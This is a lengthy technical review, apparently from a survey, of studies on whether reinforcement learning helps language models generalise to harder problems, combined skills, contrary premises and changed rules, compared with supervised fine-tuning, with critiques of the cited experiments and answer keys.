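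Developers can also make hard problems easier to learn from. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) took a set of 4,428 olympiad problems and picked out those that a 4B model solved less than a quarter of the time. They gave the model part of a human solution to each as a hint and let it write its own. They trained the model on its correct solutions with supervised fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning. The model scored higher on three competition benchmarks than it did with reinforcement learning alone. Training directly on the human solutions worked much worse, perhaps because they were too unlike the model's own reasoning.

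### Larger versions of the same problem

The studies above compare collections of different problems, so harder problems may also differ in topic. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has more control because it generates problems from 40 templates in arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic. Each template's complexity can be adjusted, for example by changing the size of a matrix or the number of people in a logic puzzle, and a program computes the answer.

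They tested three ways of making a problem harder:

- a larger version of a familiar problem
- a problem that combines two skills
- a problem that looks familiar but calls for a new method

For each experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems at the two lowest levels of complexity, sampling 64 answers per problem. They reported averages over the last five evaluations, which avoids the bias of picking the version of the model that scored best on the test.

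For larger versions, the model trained on levels 1 and 2 and took a test of 100 problems at level 3. These are some of the gains, in percentage points:

| Problems | Levels 1–2 (as in training) | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over templates | +38 | +19 |
| Logic puzzles | +61 | +53 |
| Geometry | +31 | +8 |
| Average for a second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +51 | +24 |

The first row comes from Dziri (2025), a summary also titled *OMEGA* and published by the research institute Ai2. On average, about half of the gain carried over to problems one level harder. This is good evidence of generalisation, since the model had not trained on any problems at that level. Nearly all of the gain carried over in the logic puzzles, which give clues about who lives in which house.

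Transfer to much harder problems was weaker. In one set of experiments, the model had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers (the largest number that divides both). Training on difficulty levels 1 and 2 raised its level-3 score from 6% to 10% but left its level-5 score at 3%. Training on levels 1 to 4 did not raise the level-5 score either.

Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning may not give models the skills for more complex tasks. But the numbers in these problems grow from 4 to 7 digits at level 1 to 20 to 25 digits at level 4. For two 20-digit numbers, the standard method takes about 40 divisions, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. A model could know the method and still fail almost every time. Giving the model a calculator would help show whether it lacks the method or makes arithmetic mistakes.

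*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline on programming tasks. Its benchmark, DELTA, includes tasks in which the model writes a program to predict the path of a ball bouncing inside a polygon. A 4B model was trained on basic versions of six kinds of task. It then solved 70–85% of new basic problems, 50–75% of easy ones, 15–50% of medium ones and fewer than 10% of hard ones. Before training, it had rarely solved the harder versions.

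### Combining two skills

In *OMEGA*, Sun and colleagues tested whether a model could combine two skills after training on 500 problems for each skill but none that required both. The model often scored above 69% on each skill separately, but most gains on the combined problems were small or zero. The two largest were from 30% to about 38% and from 5% to 20%, on tests of 20 to 50 problems.

The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning fits patterns within each skill instead of teaching flexible strategies. The results don't establish this, because some of the problems meant to combine two skills need more than those two skills. In one experiment, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and the real roots of polynomials. It was then tested on problems such as finding the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² +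 1, which has no real roots, so finding real roots would not reveal it. The model would have to adapt the method for whole numbers to polynomials, which it never had to do in training. Training brought no gain on these problems.

In the case where the score rose from 5% to 20%, the model had not mastered both skills. It scored about 80% on problems that involved rotating polygons, but only 22% on problems that involved patterns of letters. If a combined problem required one independent success at each skill, we would expect a score of about 18%, and the measured 20% is no worse than that.

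In DELTA, skills combined much better. After training on separate kinds of bouncing-ball task, the model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of them, such as a moving container with gravity, up from almost none. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining skills is easier in programming because a model can merge two pieces of code without inventing a new line of reasoning.

### Rewarding the combination itself

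In both of these tests, the model never practised combining skills during training. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that did. The model first learned simple operations on strings of letters. For example, one operation might move each letter forward one place in the alphabet and another might reverse the string, so applying both to "cab" gives "dbc" and then "cbd". Through reinforcement learning, the model then learned to apply one operation after another.

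The model learned to solve unseen combinations of operations, including chains longer than any in training. The ability also carried over to a different task, as long as the model could already perform that task's basic operations. Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach new skills by combining old ones. Unlike the polynomial problem in *OMEGA*, these problems require only operations the model can already perform, applied in order.

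*Composition-RL* (2026) extends this approach to mathematics by joining two problems, so that the answer to the first supplies a number for the second. Models trained on these pairs did better on chains of three problems than models trained on single problems:

| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8B | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14B | 70.1% | 80.4% |
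| 30B | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These gains are large, though part of them may come from models getting used to the unusual format of the joined problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that practising single skills did not reliably teach models to combine them, while practising combined tasks improved both the single skills and the ability to combine them.

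The model may first need to learn the component skills. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied questions that require a model to recall learned facts and use new information from the prompt. Reinforcement learning taught the model to combine these two abilities only if supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had first taught it each one separately.

In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned through reinforcement learning to solve chains of three to five algebra problems if its earlier SFT had included some chains of two. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual problems. The paper notes that this is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

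All-wrong groups may explain the different results. A model that gets each step of a chain right half the time will complete a two-step chain 25% of the time, but a five-step chain only about 3% of the time. A model that has never seen a chain may do much worse. Starting with short chains gives the algorithm some successes to reward before the model moves on to longer ones, whereas starting with long chains may give it none. Yuan and colleagues trained on shorter chains than those in *Select and Improve*, which could account for the difference.

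*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation with tests on chains of four string operations. Reinforcement learning alone left the model's score below 3%. SFT on combined examples raised the score to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. With a simpler set of operations, the scores were 48% after SFT and 61% after the reinforcement learning that followed. The runs with reinforcement learning alone used twice as many training tokens, so a shortage of training doesn't explain their failure. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which uses the operations from Yuan and colleagues' study, SFT on combined examples followed by reinforcement learning also improved performance on longer chains.

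How well a model learns to combine operations depends on the combination's structure as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to handle more numbers than they had trained on, and unfamiliar arrangements of operations. They learned expressions with two equal halves, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before long nested ones. They remained weaker on expressions nested on the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)), than on others with the same number of layers.

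### Finding a new method

In the last group of *OMEGA* tests, the problems look like the training problems but are meant to need a different method. For example, the model practises finding the rank of a matrix (the number of independent rows) by standard row operations. The test then uses matrices of 1s and 0s arranged like a chessboard. These have only two different rows, so their rank is 2 whatever their size, and a solver who notices this needs almost no calculation.

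Reinforcement learning improved performance on the ordinary problems, by 56 points on matrix rank. Most scores stayed near zero on the problems meant to need a new method. Sun and colleagues found that the model made the one notable gain on these, of 10 points, by using the old method on simple cases.

On the chessboard matrices, the untuned model scored 70%, and training lowered its score by 30 points. This is one of the clearest signs of harm in these experiments, and we would expect it if training had strengthened the model's tendency to use row operations. But the test had at most 50 problems, probably all very similar, so a single change in the model's approach could have affected many of them.

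The old method can still work in these tests. One problem asks for the number of paths across a 10 × 10 grid with a wall that has a single gap. The intended insight is that every path must go through the gap, which leaves only ten paths, but the usual technique of counting the paths to each square in turn gives the same answer. A model can therefore answer correctly without finding a new method, and a wrong answer may only mean that it made a mistake with the old one.

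Similarly, in DELTA's bouncing-ball tasks, the trained model still solved almost no problems in which special starting conditions make the ball repeat its path exactly.

However, another part of DELTA shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before. Sun and colleagues adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They wrote new puzzles and invented a programming language for the factories, so that the model could not have seen the solutions before. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a given sequence of colours. The untuned 4B model solved none of the test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

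Ordinary GRPO failed because every answer was wrong. Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. The model improved at first but soon stopped, and it still solved less than 0.01% of the puzzles completely. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. On 100 new puzzles of the same type, the trained model's pass@128 was 100%.

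This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than make a model's existing successes more frequent. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a small model whose entire earlier training was known. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that it had rarely solved beforehand even with many more attempts. But in both cases, the model had a chance to practise the kind of problem that it later solved, whereas in the tests with chessboard matrices and repeating paths, it had to find the new method without that practice.

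On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, training with partial credit raised the model's partial score slightly but never led to a complete solution. Sun and colleagues also tried replacing partial credit with practice on easier puzzles. Puzzles about matching patterns of colours prepared the model for the sequence puzzles, but equally difficult ones that treated the colours as binary numbers did not.

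## Do models follow a stated rule that contradicts what they have learned?

In the *OMEGA* tests, a model that kept to a familiar method could sometimes still reach the right answer. But when a problem states a premise that contradicts what the model has learned, the familiar rule gives a wrong answer.

Models trained by reinforcement learning often fail problems whose stated rule contradicts what they have learned. However, the best-known tests don't compare a model with its own untuned version, and some of their problems are faulty. Two 2026 studies that made this comparison on related tasks found that reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken a habit, depending on what the training rewards.

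### A task and its altered twin

The design comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which took 11 tasks and changed a condition in each that people normally take for granted, while keeping the general procedure the same. One task is addition, done in base 10 and in base 9, where the digits run only from 0 to 8. The sum 25 + 36 is 61 in base 10 but 62 in base 9, because 5 + 6 makes one nine and two units, so you write 2 and carry 1. In another task, the model works with programs in Python and in an invented language that is identical except that it numbers list items from one instead of zero.

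A model might fail the altered task because it misread the condition. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer also changes under the altered condition. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one (20 comes after 18). If a model passes this check but fails the addition, it probably understood the condition but couldn't add in base 9.

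The tests used 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, so the scores are out of date. All four models did substantially worse on the altered tasks, sometimes falling from nearly perfect accuracy to nearly zero, though they usually did better than chance. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misreading doesn't explain most of its drop in accuracy. The models added better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Showing GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between base 10 and the other bases but didn't close it.

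Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on procedures tied to the usual conditions. They thought a model could both reason and recite, because models that did better on an ordinary task usually also did better on the version with changed conditions.

This argument holds only if the two versions are equally hard, which is admittedly difficult to guarantee. Base 11 has one more digit than base 10, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. In a music task, the model had to name a note from a famous tune in an unusual key. A musician might recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it, which makes the altered task two steps instead of one.

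### Subtraction before multiplication

Chen and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write altered problems. They told it to find the main rule behind a MATH problem, invent a plausible rule that contradicts it, rewrite the problem to state the new rule, and solve the rewritten problem using only that rule. An answer counted as correct only if the model being tested applied the stated rule.

One example problem introduces a new order of operations called PESAMD: parentheses, exponents, subtraction and addition, then multiplication and division. The model has to evaluate (3x − 2) ÷ (x − 2) at x = 0.

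| Step | Usual order | Stated order |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | 3 × 0 = 0, then 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 − 2 = −2, then 3 × (−2) = −6 |
| Denominator | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Result | −2 ÷ −2 = 1 | −6 ÷ −2 = 3 |

The model answered 1. Across the whole test, the 7B model trained on MATH scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on altered ones. The 3B model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Chen and colleagues call the PESAMD failure "definitive evidence" that the model recites knowledge instead of reasoning flexibly.

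The drops are far too large to be chance, but this conclusion is too strong. A model that always used the usual rule would score close to zero on problems where the two rules give different answers. The 7B model solved about two in five, so it must often have followed the new rule, unless many of the rewritten problems kept their old answers. Chen and colleagues don't report checking whether they did.

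We also can't attribute the fall to reinforcement learning without the untuned models' scores on the altered problems. If the untuned 7B model's score fell from its MATH level by the same proportion as the trained model's, it would get about 38% of the altered problems right, and training would have raised scores on both tests. If it got 50% right, training would have lowered the score on the altered problems. Testing the untuned models on these problems would settle this without any new training.

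The altered problems may also be harder for reasons other than habit. MATH problems usually have numbers that work out neatly under the ordinary rules, and an invented rule can spoil this. The altered problems also come from only a subset of the ordinary ones, and that subset might have been harder to begin with. A useful control would be a new rule that contradicts nothing the models have learned, such as a definition of an unfamiliar symbol. If models followed such rules well but followed contradictory rules badly, habit would be the likely cause.

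### Faults in the altered problems

Three PhD students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged 93.34% unambiguous and 94.67% solvable. If the sample was typical, faulty problems can explain only a small part of the fall. The students were not asked whether Gemini's answers were right.

The answer to the earlier car problem, in which speed is time divided by distance, has the wrong units. Two hours divided by 120 km is 1/60 of an hour per kilometre, but the answer key gives 1/60 km/h. The PESAMD problem is also debatable, because many readers treat 3x as a single quantity when it has no multiplication sign. If the stated order does apply, the numerator is always three times the denominator, and the expression equals 3 for every x except 2.

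A third example changes the rule for counting a number's divisors from multiplying certain terms to adding them. For 12, the terms are 3 and 2, so the changed rule gives 5 and the usual one gives 6. Since 12 has six divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12), a model could reach the "recited" answer of 6 by listing them, without recalling any formula.

In a follow-up, *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical reason to expect such failures. They assume that a shortcut predicts the reward in training as well as real reasoning does and is much easier to learn. Under these assumptions, training favours the shortcut. For contrary-premise tests, they identify the shortcut as reciting the standard rules of mathematics. This fits their assumptions poorly, because a model that knows the usual order of operations still has to work out the solution to a competition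 problem. The theorem also can't show that such a shortcut exists, because it assumes one.

### Understanding a condition and then ignoring it

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Its test, ReasoningTrap, has 164 problems that resemble well-known ones but contain an unusual condition. Of these, 34 are based on AIME problems, 50 on hard MATH problems and 80 on classic puzzles. In the best-known rabbit puzzle, a pair breeds and the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the pair is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. One reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and gave the usual sequence.

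Most of these problems change a condition instead of a rule of mathematics, so they test less directly whether models follow a rule that contradicts what they have learned. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) made similar changes to elementary-school problems. Changing one phrase could reduce the performance of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 by 60%.

To separate misreading from stubbornness, Jang and colleagues used a measure called p-pass@1, which counts only answers that show an understanding of the condition. If 80 of 100 answers show it and 40 of those 80 are right, p-pass@1 is 50%. GPT-4o-mini judged understanding from the first 15 paragraphs of each answer. In each cell below, the first score is for the model that answers more directly and the second is for the reasoning model, in per cent:

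| Models compared | AIME items | MATH items | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, QwQ-32B | 59.1 / 49.2 | 56.0 / 47.6 | 40.9 / 39.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 45.1 / 33.3 | 50.5 / 34.6 | 74.3 / 38.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off and on | 46.2 / 24.1 | 55.5 / 27.5 | 74.2 / 38.5 |
| DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 | 54.7 / 49.1 | 60.7 / 48.6 | 66.2 / 51.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o, o3-mini | 38.3 / 36.9 | 42.9 / 49.6 | 63.6 / 59.3 |
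| ChatGPT-4o, o4-mini | 38.3 / 31.3 | 42.9 / 39.1 | 63.6 / 56.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off and on | 58.6 / 50.5 | 56.6 / 56.4 | 70.1 / 69.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 57.8 / 57.0 | 41.5 / 40.4 | 80.0 / 65.9 |

The reasoning model scored lower in 23 of the 24 comparisons, but many of the differences are small. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B on the AIME items, the error ranges (±7.8 and ±6.8 points) overlap.

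### Why these pairs don't isolate reinforcement learning

Four of the eight rows come from two Qwen3 models, each tested with its thinking mode on and off. These models show the largest gaps in every column. Reinforcement learning may have shaped how they behave in thinking mode, but these rows don't compare a model before and after training.

The other rows compare models that differ in several ways. DeepSeek R1 was trained with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions as well as reinforcement learning, and it started from an earlier version of V3 than the one in the table. OpenAI has not said how ChatGPT-4o is related to o3-mini or o4-mini.

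The amount of reasoning also affects scores, and more of it can raise or lower them. The table shows o4-mini at its lowest effort setting. At medium effort, it scored 42.0% on the AIME items and 51.8% on the MATH items, above ChatGPT-4o on both. Cutting Qwen3-32B's reasoning short raised its score on the altered AIME items from 33.3% to 53.7%, but lowered its score on the original AIME problems from 75.4% to 31.1%.

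P-pass@1 may favour models that answer directly. Jang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check whether any part of an answer's opening resembled a step in the reference solution, and p-pass@1 leaves out answers that fail this check. Short wrong answers often fail it. Long reasoning is more likely to pass because it is more likely to touch on the right idea, so it still counts when the final answer is wrong. On the puzzles, QwQ-32B got 38.4% of all its answers right and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 30.2%, yet QwQ scores slightly lower on p-pass@1. However, the reasoning models also score lower on ordinary pass@1 in 22 of the 24 comparisons, so the measure doesn't create the whole pattern.

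Jang and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with related models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. On the AIME items, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a p-pass@1 of 63.0%, compared with 47.5% for Open-Reasoner-Zero. They suggest that current reinforcement learning may make models more rigid. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from a version of Qwen2.5 without instruction training, so this comparison doesn't show the same model before and after reinforcement learning either. On the MATH items, Open-Reasoner-Zero got slightly more answers right overall than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (40.5% compared with 38.0%).

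The answer keys are a more serious problem. Jang and colleagues print six of the altered mathematics problems with solutions, and three of them are faulty:

- One asks for every x that satisfies (x² + 2x + 1) ÷ (x² − 1) = 2. The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero.
- One asks for the smallest positive value of a fraction built from the digits 1 to 9. The key gives 1/36, but 1/84 is possible.
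- One asks for the least value of a + b when b can be any number above 1. There is no least value, because b can always be closer to 1.

A human annotator had approved all the problems in the test. If the other 78 mathematics problems have faults at a similar rate, a model that checks its work carefully could lose points for correct answers.

### When is it reasonable to doubt the question?

Some failures in ReasoningTrap come from what Jang and colleagues call input distrust, where the model decides that an odd condition must be a typing or translation error. This is sometimes sensible, because real questions do contain errors. Someone who quotes a wrong formula when asking how many divisors 12 has probably wants to know that the formula is wrong.

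The order of operations is a convention, so a problem can use a different one without contradiction. The number of divisors of 12 is a fact that follows from what "divisor" means, so a problem that gives a different number either uses the words in a different sense or contains a mistake.

*When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) tests both kinds of case using Boolean algebra, where AB normally means "A and B" and A + B means "A or B". One problem redefines AB as A + B and asks the model to simplify an expression. Two of three models ignored the new definition, which counted as a failure. Another problem presents a false law, A + AB = B. Two models rejected it and gave the correct version, A + AB = A, which counted as a success. The third accepted the equation and concluded that A = B, which follows from the equation but counted as a failure. The right response therefore depended on whether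 the wording introduced a definition or claimed a fact.

If a model doubts the question, telling it that there is no mistake should help. Jang and colleagues tried three hints with Qwen3-32B, telling it that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions. All three raised its score. The best hint raised it from 33.3% to 45.3% on the AIME items and from 34.6% to 46.9% on the MATH items, close to its scores with thinking off. The error ranges are wide, but these gains suggest that doubt caused a good part of the loss.

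Doubt about whether a strange rule is intended doesn't explain every failure to follow it. *Code over Words* (2026) tested models on Baba Is You, a game in which players change the rules by moving blocks of text, so strange rules are clearly intentional. The models still tended to act on the familiar rules, even after acknowledging the new ones.

Recent models do much better when a prompt only redefines a word or symbol. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) used 1,244 such questions from *Inverse Scaling* (2023), each with one answer that fits the usual meaning and one that fits the new meaning. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%. Without the redefinition, both models chose the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so they had learned it but followed the new one when the prompt gave it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the new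 meaning on only 63.0% of the questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A closely related model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, did far better on questions about the special vocabulary of an invented trading desk and restaurant group. Supplying the definitions raised its score from 70% to 97%. The tasks differ in other ways, but a model may follow a redefinition more reliably in settings where people normally redefine words.

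### The same model before and after

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, tested whether a model would follow an instruction that contradicted a habit rewarded in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, rewarding only answers in a box, and then asked it to write its answer after four hash signs instead. Before training, 95.5% of its responses followed this instruction. Across five training runs that differed only in random seed, this share fell by 35, 36, 70 and 74 percentage points in four runs and rose by 2.5 points in the fifth.

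In the four runs that got worse, nearly all the responses that left out the hash signs used a box. Rewording the request didn't change which runs got worse. But models trained to use hash signs still used a box at least 99.55% of the time when asked. These results are good evidence that RLVR can make a model stop following an instruction. However, the habit was only about how to present an answer, and the effect varied greatly between runs.

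In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026), the model has to notice for itself that a familiar rule has stopped working. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games. In a typical game, a key opens a chest 80% of the time. In a few games, the lock has changed, the key never works and a hammer does. If 5% of locks have changed, the probability that this one has after k failures of the key is

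0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

This probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. With one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice if the probability is above 44%, so the best player switches after two failures.

Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly matching these probabilities. Afterwards, they chose it 10% and 77% of the time. Training moved the models towards the better choice in both cases, even though the key usually worked and they might have learned to stick with it.

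The result reversed when players in the original games rarely switched in time. When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 training runs learned it, and reinforcement learning made the model even less likely to try the hammer. The algorithm had almost no successes to reward, as with the all-wrong groups in earlier experiments. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs did learn to switch at the 1-in-232 level.

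This result may not carry over to contrary premises, because these models are tiny and learned from failed attempts instead of a stated rule. But it suggests why ordinary mathematics training might not help models reason from such premises. That training rewards the usual rules and rarely, if ever, includes a problem where following a contrary rule earns a reward.

When the model learned to switch tools during a run, it usually did so for all nine rules in the test at once. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. If larger models learn in the same way, practice with a modest number of rules that contradict what they have learned might teach them to follow other such rules.

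## Does reinforcement learning cope with new rules and causal counterfactuals better than supervised fine-tuning?

Practice with varied rules may help a model follow unfamiliar ones, but the training method may matter too. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks whose rules changed at test time, and its title became a popular summary of the difference. Later studies found that models trained with SFT can also handle new rules if the training examples include reasoning and don't always state the same rule. On causal counterfactuals, RL has usually generalised better than SFT, but only when the model could already solve some of the problems.

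### A card game and a walk through a city

In the card game, the model receives four playing cards and has to make 24, using each card's number once. The prompt states what the face cards are worth. The jack, queen and king each count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a 4, a 5, a 7 and a king, (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 makes 24 under the training rule. Under the test rule this answer is wrong, but (13 − 5) × (7 − 4) works.

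In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It learns to turn using compass directions, such as "northeast", but the test requires relative ones, such as "slightly left". Both tasks have a text version and a version with images.

Chu and colleagues first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some SFT so that it would answer in the right format. From that starting point, they continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation. These are the scores under the new rules, in per cent:

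| Task | Starting point | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

SFT clearly hurt performance here. The gains from reinforcement learning were modest, especially in the card game, where the trained model still failed about 85% of the time. The navigation scores count single steps, and with images, neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes under the new rule.

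The SFT score of 1.3% is strangely low, because the commands for going forward and stopping are the same under both rules. A model whose only mistake was to keep using compass directions should still have got many steps right, so SFT may have damaged more than the model's ability to follow the new rule.

Reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when the images changed and the rules stayed the same. The model was trained on routes in New York, then tested on 18 routes in cities around the world. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 3 routes (16.7%) to 14 (77.8%), while SFT lowered it to 2.

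The card-game set-up favoured reinforcement learning in one respect. The model had up to five tries at each problem, with feedback after each mistake, both during reinforcement learning and in the test, whereas SFT used only single correct answers. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning with one try per problem added only 0.48 points under the new rule, compared with 5.99 points with ten tries.

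Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples that contained mistakes and feedback. The model still got worse under the new rule, and they concluded that the problem was SFT itself, not its data. But these examples presumably all used the same rule for face cards, so the model could still learn to ignore the rule in the prompt.

### What the SFT examples left out

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn to ignore instructions that never change. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In the SFT examples for Sokoban, they always named the moves up, down, left and right. When they renamed the moves in the prompt, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4, the trained models' success rate fell to zero.

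They then built a "fake" version of this test. The prompt gave the moves new names, but the scorer accepted only the old ones. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 93% of these puzzles, compared with 98% of ordinary ones, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the new names.

Using different words for the moves in each training example raised Qwen's success rate with new names from zero to between 84% and 92%. This supports the idea that practising a range of rules helps a model to follow others.

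The card game was harder to fix. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent:

| Training | Face cards count as 10 (as in training) | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Some numbers from 14 to 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 61 | 23 | 6 | 2 |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 78 | 71 | 7 | 3 |
| SFT with reasoning | 95 | 90 | 86 | 80 |
| SFT with reasoning, varied rules | 96 | 93 | 89 | 84 |
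| Reinforcement learning | 93 | 80 | 80 | 69 |

Varying the rules helped a lot when face cards counted as 5, but hardly at all when they counted as 11, 12 and 13, the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested. The larger numbers may be the reason. Models trained on answers alone also failed the problems in the last column, which kept the training rule but included larger numbers. The original test therefore combined a new rule with unfamiliar arithmetic, and the arithmetic may have contributed as much as the rule to SFT's low scores.

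SFT with reasoning did better than reinforcement learning in this table, but its success depended partly on reinforcement learning, because Lin and colleagues took the worked solutions from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained on each task by reinforcement learning. They also reported the version of each model with the best average score on the tests themselves. Their results are good evidence that SFT can pass on a skill that still works when the rules change, but they don't show that SFT could have produced the skill without reinforcement learning.

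Their Sokoban comparison is weaker because the Llama model solved only 43% of the ordinary puzzles after reinforcement learning. It had not learned the task well enough for us to conclude much about generalisation from its scores on altered puzzles.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, a 2026 paper on models that read images as well as text, also proposes narrowing the gap through the data, by filtering the SFT examples.

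### Does reinforcement learning only restore what SFT took away?

SFT may also go on for too long. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, measured performance throughout training instead of only at the end. In the card game, the Llama model's score under the new rule peaked at step 140 of SFT and had declined by step 1,100, even though its score under the training rule kept improving. Reinforcement learning after SFT recovered some of the loss, but generally not enough to beat the early peak. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) describes the same pattern and adds that the recovery lowered the model's accuracy on the training task.

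Part of the reason may be that many sets of cards have several solutions. SFT makes the formula in the training example more likely and other correct formulas less likely, whereas reinforcement learning rewards any formula that works.

Jin and colleagues also tested the idea on ordinary benchmarks. They trained two Qwen2.5 models by SFT on worked solutions, then by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and averaged their scores on six tests of other abilities. The 7B model scored 55.3% at its best point during SFT, 51.1% at the end of SFT and 54.6% after reinforcement learning. For the 3B model, the scores were 46.4%, 42.0% and 43.6%. Reinforcement learning recovered about 85% of the drop in the 7B model's score and 36% of the drop in the 3B model's.

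Reinforcement learning left some of the 7B model's losses from SFT in place and also produced some new gains, so "restoring" doesn't quite describe its effect. The model's score for following instructions fell from 61.4% to 52.1% during SFT and hardly changed afterwards. On SuperGPQA, a test of specialist knowledge, reinforcement learning raised its score from 26.4% to 32.1%, well above the 27.7% it had scored at the early peak.

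The early peak is also a demanding baseline. Jin and colleagues found it by looking at the out-of-domain scores, so it partly reflects lucky variation between measurements. A developer who checked only problems like those in training would have no reason to stop at that point, because performance on them was still improving.

In the card game, reinforcement learning restored performance only when the model could already solve roughly 40–80% of the problems under the training rule. Jin and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning's well-known need for a mixture of right and wrong answers. Chu and colleagues had already found that reinforcement learning failed without any SFT, because the model's rambling answers earned no useful rewards, and that it also failed after far too much SFT.

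### How to answer a causal counterfactual

The card game prompt contains all the information the model needs, but a causal counterfactual, like the earlier question about a program with a hidden number, leaves some of it out. Sometimes more than one hidden value fits the observed result.

A short program has a visible input x and a hidden whole number r between 1 and 9. If x is 10 or less, the program adds x and r. If x is above 10, it adds them when r is below 5 and multiplies them otherwise. It then returns the remainder after dividing the result by 5. If a run with x = 10 returned 2, what would the same run have returned with x = 20?

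1. **Infer the hidden factor.** The sum 10 + r leaves a remainder of 2, so r must be 2 or 7.
2. **Change one input.** Set x to 20 and keep r as it was.
3. **Predict the result.** If r is 2, the program computes 20 + 2 = 22 and returns 2. If r is 7, it computes 20 × 7 = 140 and returns 0.

The possible answers are therefore 2 and 0. Running the program again with x = 20 would draw a new r and could return anything from 0 to 4, whereas the observed run rules out 1, 3 and 4. If the question included the fact that r was 7, the answer would be 0. Researchers call questions that give r interventional, and these are easier.

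### Training on branches, testing on loops

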